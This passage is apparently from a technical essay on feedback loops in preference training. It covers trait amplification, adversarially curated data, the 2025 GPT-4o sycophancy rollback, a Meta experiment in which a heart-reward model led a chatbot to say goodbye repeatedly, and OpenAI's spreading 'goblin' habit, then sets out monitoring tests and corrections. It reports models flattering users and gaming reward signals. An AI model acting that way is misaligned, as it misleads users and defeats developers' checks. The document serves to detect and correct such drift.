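The researchers tested the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and the researchers used simulated choices to select 2,500 of them for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely an image was to show an aeroplane, aeroplanes dominated the generated images within ten rounds.

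A second run is more relevant to judges who think they are rewarding quality. Its reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever category it predicted, which was not designed to favour any category. The mix of categories still became steadily less even, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds of object than others. In a run where two thirds of the data were real pictures, the mix stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

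### When some judges pull the other way

The calculation so far assumes that all judges share the same fixed tastes. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add people who choose by a different reward, such as workers paid by a rival company to sabotage the training data. The average honest reward keeps rising if the covariance between exp(reward) for the honest judges and for the saboteurs is positive. If the covariance is negative, the average honest reward is no longer guaranteed to rise, although honest judges may still outweigh the saboteurs.

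A small determined group can cancel a much larger one whose preference is mild. Suppose the trait is now a useful one, such as giving a test for under-proofed bread, and honest judges favour it with the same 0.5 edge. A share m of the judges always rejects it. With K = 2, the recursion becomes

new q = q + [0.245 × (1 − m) − m] × q(1 − q)

The bracket reaches zero when m is about 20%. So if one judge in five always rejects the trait, it stops spreading, even though the other four prefer it. Annotators who misread an instruction would have the same effect as malicious ones, and so would annotators who secretly submit a model judge's choices as their own.

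Wei and Zhang also show that adding real data doesn't guarantee a defence. If 30% of judges always reject the test, it eventually disappears from the answers. If half the training data is reference data that includes the test 10% of the time, the test settles at 9% of answers. That prevents most of the damage, but the honest judges alone would have raised the share to 12.7%.

### When models train on each other's answers

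Outside data may come from another model that is also changing. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that train on real data, on each other's output and on answers that people selected. They prove that the pair settles at a single stable point if both use enough real data. The required share depends on how strongly each model reacts to changes in its training data.

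More human feedback can make a model worse by its own users' standards. Suppose extra feedback makes a captioning model one unit more accurate and one unit less detailed. An image generator trains on the captions, and its images then influence the next captions. If each unit of lost detail lowers the accuracy of those next captions by two units, the net change in accuracy is 1 − 2 = −1.

The paper's own numerical example is less convincing. More feedback lowers the reward at the point it describes, but with the example's numbers, repeated training would move away from that point. One combination of features changes sign and grows by a factor of about 1.6 on each pass through both models, which conflicts with the theorem's assumption that training converges.

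The image experiment provides better support because both models did settle. Simulated users preferred warm colours for one model and cool colours for the other. Zhang and colleagues started with half real and half selected images, then added 2,000 selected images per round for the warm-colour model. Its reward rose when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but fell in a setting where the share was higher. Adding these images also cut the share of real images in its data from 50% to 40%. A developer who uses a second model's answers for variety therefore needs to know what that model's judges reward.

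### When judges' tastes follow the model

Judges may also come to prefer whatever they see most often. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents judges' tastes as a list of weights on an answer's features. After each round, the weights move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's answers.

A shift in the judges' taste can reverse the compliment forecast. Suppose the judges start with the same 0.5 edge for compliments, but their taste moves 10% of the way towards the model's output each round. If 10% of answers contain compliments at the start, the judges mostly see answers without them. With K = 2, the share of answers with compliments peaks at about 23% after ten rounds. By then the judges have begun to prefer plain answers, and the compliments die out. If the share starts at 40%, with the same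 initial preference, it passes half after two rounds, the judges' taste for compliments strengthens, and compliments eventually appear in every answer.

Wei and colleagues prove this kind of lock-in for training without reference data. Any single answer can become the permanent winner if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and the judges' tastes. Enough reference data, by contrast, leads to one outcome regardless of the starting point. Their sufficient condition is

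s × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

where s is the share of selected synthetic data. L_p limits how much a change in the model can alter the next round's picks, and L_w does the same for a change in the judges' tastes. With τ for how sharply judges distinguish between answers,

L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ)

Even when judges barely distinguish between answers, L_p is close to 6, so the condition always requires s to be below one sixth. In the compliment example, τ is 0.25 and the synthetic share must stay below about 7%. That is much stricter than the example needs, because with half reference data the update rules already have only one balance point, where compliments appear in 8.4% of answers. The theorem is good evidence that reference data can prevent lock-in, but it isn't a reliable way to estimate how much a developer should buy.

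The main experiments fall even further outside the guarantee. They used τ = 5, for which the condition allows less than one synthetic example in ten billion, yet the runs with reference data used 10% synthetic images. The output of these runs still stayed close to an even mix of the ten categories, whether users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats. Without reference data, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred them, and the model shifted towards cats when users initially preferred cats.

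Those results provide little evidence about drifting tastes, because the drift was only 1% per round. After 20 rounds, the initial taste still had 82% of its weight, so a theory with fixed preferences would predict almost the same result. It is also uncertain whether annotators' tastes drift this way at all.

A further experiment aimed to keep each of four vulnerable picture categories above 8% of the output. When half the data came from outside the loop, drawn evenly from all ten categories, the four ended at between 5.9% and 7.7%. Choosing the outside pictures to favour the vulnerable categories kept all four above 8%, with only a third of the data coming from outside. Collection cost slightly more in total because the researchers assigned higher prices to pictures in those categories.

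### Loops without a judge

If nobody selects answers, the reward edge is zero and the recursion predicts no change on average. Chance and imperfect copying can still cause model collapse, as in work by Shumailov and co-workers that Zhang and colleagues cite, whereas the compliments spread because judges reward them.

The two respond differently to sample size. Suppose one answer in 1,000 uses a rare style, and the next model trains on 1,000 unselected answers. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses the style, in which case a model that copies its data exactly will never use it again. With 10,000 answers, the chance falls below one in 20,000. Adding answers does not stop the compliments from growing, because their growth comes from a consistent preference.

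Adding real data helps with both problems. Ferbach and colleagues prove that training on a mix of real data and unselected model output can return to the model that best fits the real data, provided that training starts near that model and that the model is accurate enough. If a judge selects the model output, training settles at a different point, as in the compliments example, which settled at 12.7% instead of 10%.

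*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traits grow when language models repeatedly train on their own output. An idempotent operation changes nothing further when repeated. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism, hopelessness and contempt for humanity. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100 on 12 prompts. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points above the starting model's.

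In the main imitation tests, each new model started from the initial model and trained on its predecessor's answers or documents, with nobody selecting among them. Traits mostly stayed level or faded. In the document tests, which covered three of the traits, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. These results fit the zero-edge prediction, although it doesn't explain why traits often faded. They probably faded because a restarted model that sees few examples doesn't fully learn the trait and keeps some of the initial model's behaviour.

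The rare increases look more like accidents of small samples than a consistent tendency to grow. Superstitious optimism grew in one set-up with 24 starting examples but nearly vanished with 26. In the document tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, amplification occurred with 30 new documents per cycle but not with 50. If half the answers have a trait, a random sample of 30 has a standard error of nine percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for a sample of 1,000. In one test of a mystical, effusive tone, the trait stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle.

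Reruns also suggest that amplification is fragile. When the researchers repeated cases of amplification from the same starting model with new random seeds, the trait was amplified again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the starting model, this happened in only one of 170 runs. The second figure overstates the fragility because some of the retrained models never acquired the trait, so there was nothing to amplify.

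### Always preferring the newer model

The results changed when Roe and colleagues used DPO. In each cycle, the previous model wrote the preferred answers and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. When each new model continued from the previous one, traits grew across a wide range of settings. The mystical tone and superstitious optimism grew strongly, and contempt for humanity grew moderately. Misalignment, here a tendency to give risky financial advice, barely changed.

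This loop always treats the newer model's answer as the one people prefer, without asking a judge, so a growing trait keeps its advantage however extreme it becomes. Real judges might like mild optimism but reject an answer about golden threads of fortune. The experiment therefore shows what a one-way preference can do over many cycles, but not how often people have one.

Continuing to train the previous model isn't enough by itself to make a trait grow. A 4-billion-parameter model that continued training on its own documents showed no significant amplification. Training with DPO had both a preference in one direction and a policy that kept the effects of earlier cycles.

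When each DPO cycle restarted from the initial model, traits mostly stopped growing. Restarts also helped in Wolf and colleagues' reward-model experiments, but the result here probably depends on how lightly the researchers trained. Each cycle after the first usually had only 40 to 160 pairs, and the model saw each pair once. The DPO formula used earlier to examine Pan and colleagues' results predicts that a trait can still grow sharply after a restart if training reaches the optimum. If the initial model shows a trait in 10% of answers and the previous model shows it in 20%, the odds ratio is 2.25. With β = 0.1, DPO raises that ratio to the tenth power, which takes the trait from 10% to 99.7% in one cycle.

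Restarting the policy doesn't remove a preference that remains in the training pairs, and heavier training can teach that preference again from the beginning. There is a hint of this in the experiment. Among the restarted runs, the trait grew only in the set-up that combined a constant learning rate with a large data set per cycle, and it stopped growing after the second cycle.

Amplification was also easier to miss under DPO. In the imitation tests, growing traits usually came with obvious damage, such as answers made almost entirely of lucky emojis. Under continual DPO, GPT-4o-mini often still rated the answers as coherent, although their sentences became much shorter in some runs. For superstitious optimism, the model's word choices became less predictable as the trait grew, except in runs that broke down. A developer who watches only for nonsense or repetition could therefore miss a growing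 trait.

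## Checking each round and correcting drift

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update four days later because the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. The new model did well in offline tests, which use stored prompts, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the model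 because users had responded well.

It completed the release on Friday and by Sunday had seen enough to act. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests showed and how the released model behaved, but it is less sure what caused the sycophancy. A shorter post from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer post gives only an "early assessment" that the changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user ratings probably amplified the shift. Neither post reports a training run without the ratings, which would have tested this explanation.

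The user trial was also a poor check on this update. OpenAI's trials measured thumbs ratings among other things, so a model trained to earn them could do well whether or not its answers had improved. The same problem arises when a developer uses a reward model to check the model trained on its scores. Suppose the reward model gives flattering answers an extra point, and training raises their share from 20% to 80%. The average score rises by 0.6 points even if nothing else changes, and testing on new prompts or a larger sample would show the same rise.

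OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, consider an early trial for volunteers and put more emphasis on long-term satisfaction.

### When approval rises and answers get worse

Later evidence makes OpenAI's suspicion about user ratings more plausible. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled test at Meta. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on an answer, which users do for about one in 1,000 answers. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, and tested each on at least a million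 live prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The most heavily trained version of the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking.

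Problems began when training made hearts a goal, and the worst version would have won a live trial that counted only hearts. Hearts had seemed a sensible target because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the product. The reward model also predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

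Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar conflict in feedback from Claude users. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. The data are observational, and some people may want to defer to a model.

User signals can still help with training. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64% by adding mouse movements and gaze data from 59 workers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports mixed results from using users' reactions in real chat logs. A developer who trains on any of these signals needs to check the model with a separate measure that is not used as a training reward.

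### Expert judgments from outside the loop

The most important check uses prompts that never enter training. Before the first round, the developer should set aside about 1,200 prompts from real use, with extra ones on subjects where mistakes are especially harmful. After each round, experts who don't label the training data compare the new policy's answers with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. They should also mark each answer as acceptable or not, to catch flaws that both answers share.

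Comparing each policy only with its predecessor can hide a slow decline. If every new policy wins 48% of the time against the previous one, each result looks like noise. But under the Bradley–Terry model, after ten such rounds the policy wins only 31% of the time against the starting model.

Comparisons with the starting model can't reveal weaknesses that the new policy shares with it, so the experts should also compare the policy with an outside model. If the policy keeps beating the starting model but wins less often against a fixed set of outside answers on, say, medical questions, the loop is probably missing something that other developers have found. This comparison can't reveal faults that all the models share. Making both comparisons on 1,200 prompts takes 2,400 judgments, or $24,000 at $10 each, so a smaller team might compare with the outside model only every few rounds.

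Even unseen prompts become less useful as a test if the developer repeatedly uses them to choose between policies. Replacing a quarter of the prompts each round limits this and leaves the rest for comparing results over time. Lambert describes many models that scored very well on automated chat tests but did poorly in general use. By contrast, Olmo 3's developers preferred a version that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning to others with higher chat scores.

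Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning can catch broken training runs. Lambert notes that training of this kind barely changes scores on some of them, so a drop of 10 to 20 points suggests a fault in the set-up. Small drops are harder to interpret because scores vary between runs. In data from Olmo 3, repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. A two-point difference between single runs is therefore unremarkable on GPQA but large on MMLU.

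### How many comparisons a check needs

The figures here are arithmetic, and they assume independent comparisons, with one pair per prompt. If two models are equally good, the margin of error from 400 untied comparisons at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.049

or about 5 percentage points. This doesn't mean that 400 comparisons will reliably detect a five-point fall. If the true win rate drops from 50% to 45%, a test on 400 comparisons detects it only about 52% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the developer needs

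n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.45 × 0.55)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. If a third of comparisons end in ties, getting 780 untied ones takes about 1,170 in total, so the test set above has 1,200 prompts.

This calculation compares one measured win rate with a fixed 50%. Detecting a fall from 50% in one round to 45% in the next takes about 1,560 untied comparisons per round, because both win rates are uncertain.

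Finding rare faults requires larger samples or a targeted search. If a fault appears in none of 300 answers, its true rate could still be as high as 1%. A developer who tests ten independent measures at the 5% level will get at least one false alarm in 40% of rounds where nothing has changed. After an alarm, the developer should first repeat the test on new prompts, unless the suspected harm is serious enough to pause at once.

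### Testing the reward model on the newest answers

A reward model can stay accurate on old comparisons while failing on the answers the policy has just learned to write. The developer should therefore have experts pick the better answer in pairs from the latest policy, and check how often the reward model scores the expert's choice higher.

Accuracy may also fall because the answers have become more alike and the choices harder. The reward model's confidence helps separate the two cases. Suppose the model agrees with the experts on 60% of the new pairs. If its average confidence in its choices is 61%, the answers in each pair are probably just close in quality. If its confidence is 80%, it is seriously wrong about the new answers and needs retraining.

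The same calculation can measure the gap between reward and human judgment for the policy as a whole. For each test prompt, the developer uses the difference in score between the new answer and the starting model's answer to predict the new answer's chance of winning, then averages these chances to get a predicted win rate. This avoids comparing raw scores from different reward models, whose scales may differ. If the predicted win rate rises from 70% to 85% between rounds while the rate at which experts prefer the new answers falls from 62% to 55%, the policy is overoptimising.

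Neither test reveals an error that the experts share. A second group of experts can check some of the same answers, with more time and different sources, to estimate roughly how common such errors are.

### Length, format and habits nobody listed

A program can count the words, headings, bullet points, apologies and refusals in every answer with very little compute. Lambert lists stock phrases, repetition, hedging and excessive apology among the common signs of overoptimisation, and these are also easy to count.

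These measures detect a change in style but don't show whether it is bad. Lambert cites Starling Beta, a 2024 model whose answers grew longer during preference training while it rose ten places in a ranking based on human votes. To find out whether length itself raises the reward, the developer should compare long and short answers to the same prompt, because harder prompts may need longer answers. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward among 64 answers to each prompt. Their correction reduced the average size of this correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and did better than an earlier method that adjusted for length across all prompts together.

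Length checks would have missed the unwanted goodbyes at Meta, because average length changed by no more than 2%. Counting "bye" would have caught them, but only if someone had thought to count it. About 630 answers from each model are enough to detect a rise from 0.72% to 2.8% with 80% power, by the usual sample-size formula.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread because nobody had checked for it. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" in a few of its answers asked colleagues to include it in their investigation of the complaints, and they found that ChatGPT's use of the word had risen by 175%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 used the word even more.

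OpenAI then found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest. Researchers compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the data sets. Mentions had also grown at nearly the same relative rate in training samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them.

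The company removed that reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and picked up the habit too. OpenAI found many examples of it in GPT-5.5's supervised training data, so reusing its models' own answers probably reinforced the habit. The comparison of rewards is strong evidence about where the habit started, but the role of the reused answers is less certain because OpenAI doesn't report a training run without them.

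A developer can search for such habits without guessing them in advance. The starting model and the new policy answer the same prompts, and a program lists the words and phrases whose frequency has changed most. Since some will change by chance, the developer should find candidates on half the prompts and confirm them on the other half. OpenAI's comparison of rewards on the same task can then show which signal favours the confirmed words and phrases. This search finds changes in wording but can miss a change in what the answers recommend.

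### Agreement that deserves correction

The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used on preference data flags an answer only if it fails to correct a claim that needed correcting. Counting how often a model agrees with users would also treat correct agreement as a fault. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. It can also identify answers that wrongly challenge a valid claim. Developers should count these too, because efforts to reduce sycophancy can go too far.

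The test should include whatever personal information the product gives the model. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A model could therefore pass a test that leaves out personal information and still flatter users when it is given their details.

The developer should test separately whether the model defers to a claim in the question and whether it gives in when a user objects to its answer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, taken from stages before and after preference training. Every base model already deferred to suggested answers, and did so more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable person. Base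 models mostly kept their answers when a user merely objected, while every version trained beyond the base stage gave in more often.

The share of changed answers can mislead because a model switches only if the suggestion outweighs the lead its own answer had. Suppose one model's answer leads by 3 points in log-odds and a suggestion takes away 2, so it keeps its answer. Another model's answer leads by 1 point and the suggestion takes away 1.5, so it switches. Only the second model would count as sycophantic, even though the first was influenced more. A developer who can read the model's answer probabilities can avoid this mistake by comparing rounds on questions with similar leads.

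Developers can also check for problems before a round of policy training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy grows when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting policy's high-reward answers. If sycophantic answers make up 10% of all samples but 25% of the top-scoring tenth, the developer should correct the reward model before training. This check depends on accurate labels for which answers are sycophantic.

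### Variety and pairs that still differ

To measure diversity, the developer can sample eight answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts, group them by main recommendation, and calculate the share of pairs whose recommendations differ. Eight answers form 28 pairs. If the answers split evenly between two recommendations, 16 pairs differ, or 57%. If seven agree and one doesn't, only 7 pairs differ, or 25%. A fall in the average across prompts is a sign that later comparisons will offer fewer real alternatives.

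This measure doesn't measure quality, since variety may fall because the policy has stopped making mistakes or rise because it has started making new ones. Counting varied wording can't replace this measure, because in Roe and colleagues' experiments word choice often became less predictable as an unwanted trait grew.

For a suspected trait, the developer needs three numbers: how many answers have it, how many pairs have it in only one answer, and how often that answer wins. The second number is low for both rare and nearly universal traits, as the 2q(1 − q) formula shows, so the developer needs the first to tell these cases apart. The third shows whether the judges favor or disfavor the trait.

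Real data sets vary widely in how many useful pairs they contain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the two answers were equally agreeable in 39.6% of pairs in Anthropic's data, 51.8% in Chatbot Arena and 69.8% in Community Alignment. Getting 780 pairs in which one answer is more agreeable than the other would take about 1,290 comparisons from Anthropic's data and 2,580 from Community Alignment. These counts cover only traits somebody has thought to measure, so they complement the search for unexpected words and the experts' open-ended impressions.

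### Choosing a correction

A developer should set the limits that trigger action before seeing a round's results, because good headline scores make it tempting to explain away a warning. The GPT-4o update also shows why developers should test the final combination of changes. If the combination fails, training versions that each leave out one change can help find the cause.

Outside candidates are the right correction when a fault is so common that the next batch will contain fewer than about 200 pairs that differ on it. If plenty of pairs differ but the judge still chooses the faulty answer, more candidates won't help, and the developer should replace the judge, give it better sources or rewrite its instructions. In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, instructing a model judge to emphasize values such as supportiveness, instead of playing them down, raised the trained policy's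 inappropriate agreement by about 3 points.

If the judge is right and only the reward model is wrong, new labels and retraining should be enough. Restarting the policy makes sense when it has lost variety or keeps exploiting a corrected reward model, as happened in Wolf and colleagues' continued runs. Restarting won't remove a bad preference that remains in the labels.

Training should stop when experts prefer the last released version to the new one, when nobody can reliably check the answers that matter most, or when a serious fault has no known cause. It should also stop if two rounds in a row bring no measurable improvement, since further training adds risk for no clear benefit. The previous version should stay ready for use. A consistent warning from experienced testers is enough reason to delay a release.

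| Symptom | Likely cause | Test to confirm it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while expert win rate falls | Overoptimisation | Ask experts to judge the reward model's favourites among new answers | Return to the last good checkpoint, label new pairs and retrain the reward model |
| Reward model is confident but wrong on new answers only | Poor coverage | Compare its accuracy on old and new pairs that experts find equally clear | Add fresh comparisons and keep the sound old ones |
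| Training judge approves answers that experts reject | Persuasive errors or a biased judge | Give the judge the same pairs with more time and better sources | Equip or replace the judge, then relabel the affected pairs |
| Nearly every answer has the same fault | The policy offers no clean alternative | Sample several answers to each prompt | Add outside or human-edited candidates |
| Answers grow longer with no gain in expert ratings | Reward for length | Score long and short answers with the same content | Correct the reward model and add pairs where the shorter answer wins |
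| Agreement with false claims rises | User ratings, labels or judge instructions reward it | Retrain with one signal removed at a time | Remove or reduce that signal and add pairs where a correction wins |
| An odd phrase spreads | A narrow reward or reused model output | Compare rewards for answers to the same task with and without it | Remove the reward and filter the reused data |
| Variety falls without a gain in correctness | The policy has narrowed over repeated updates | Train a restarted policy on the same reward model and compare | Restart the policy and train it for less time |
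| Users approve but expert testers are uneasy | The tests don't measure the problem | Collect the testers' examples and write a new test from them | Delay the release until the new test gives an answer |
| Experts prefer the starting model and no cause is clear | Several faults, or one nobody has measured | Repeat the comparison on new prompts | Stop training and keep the previous release |
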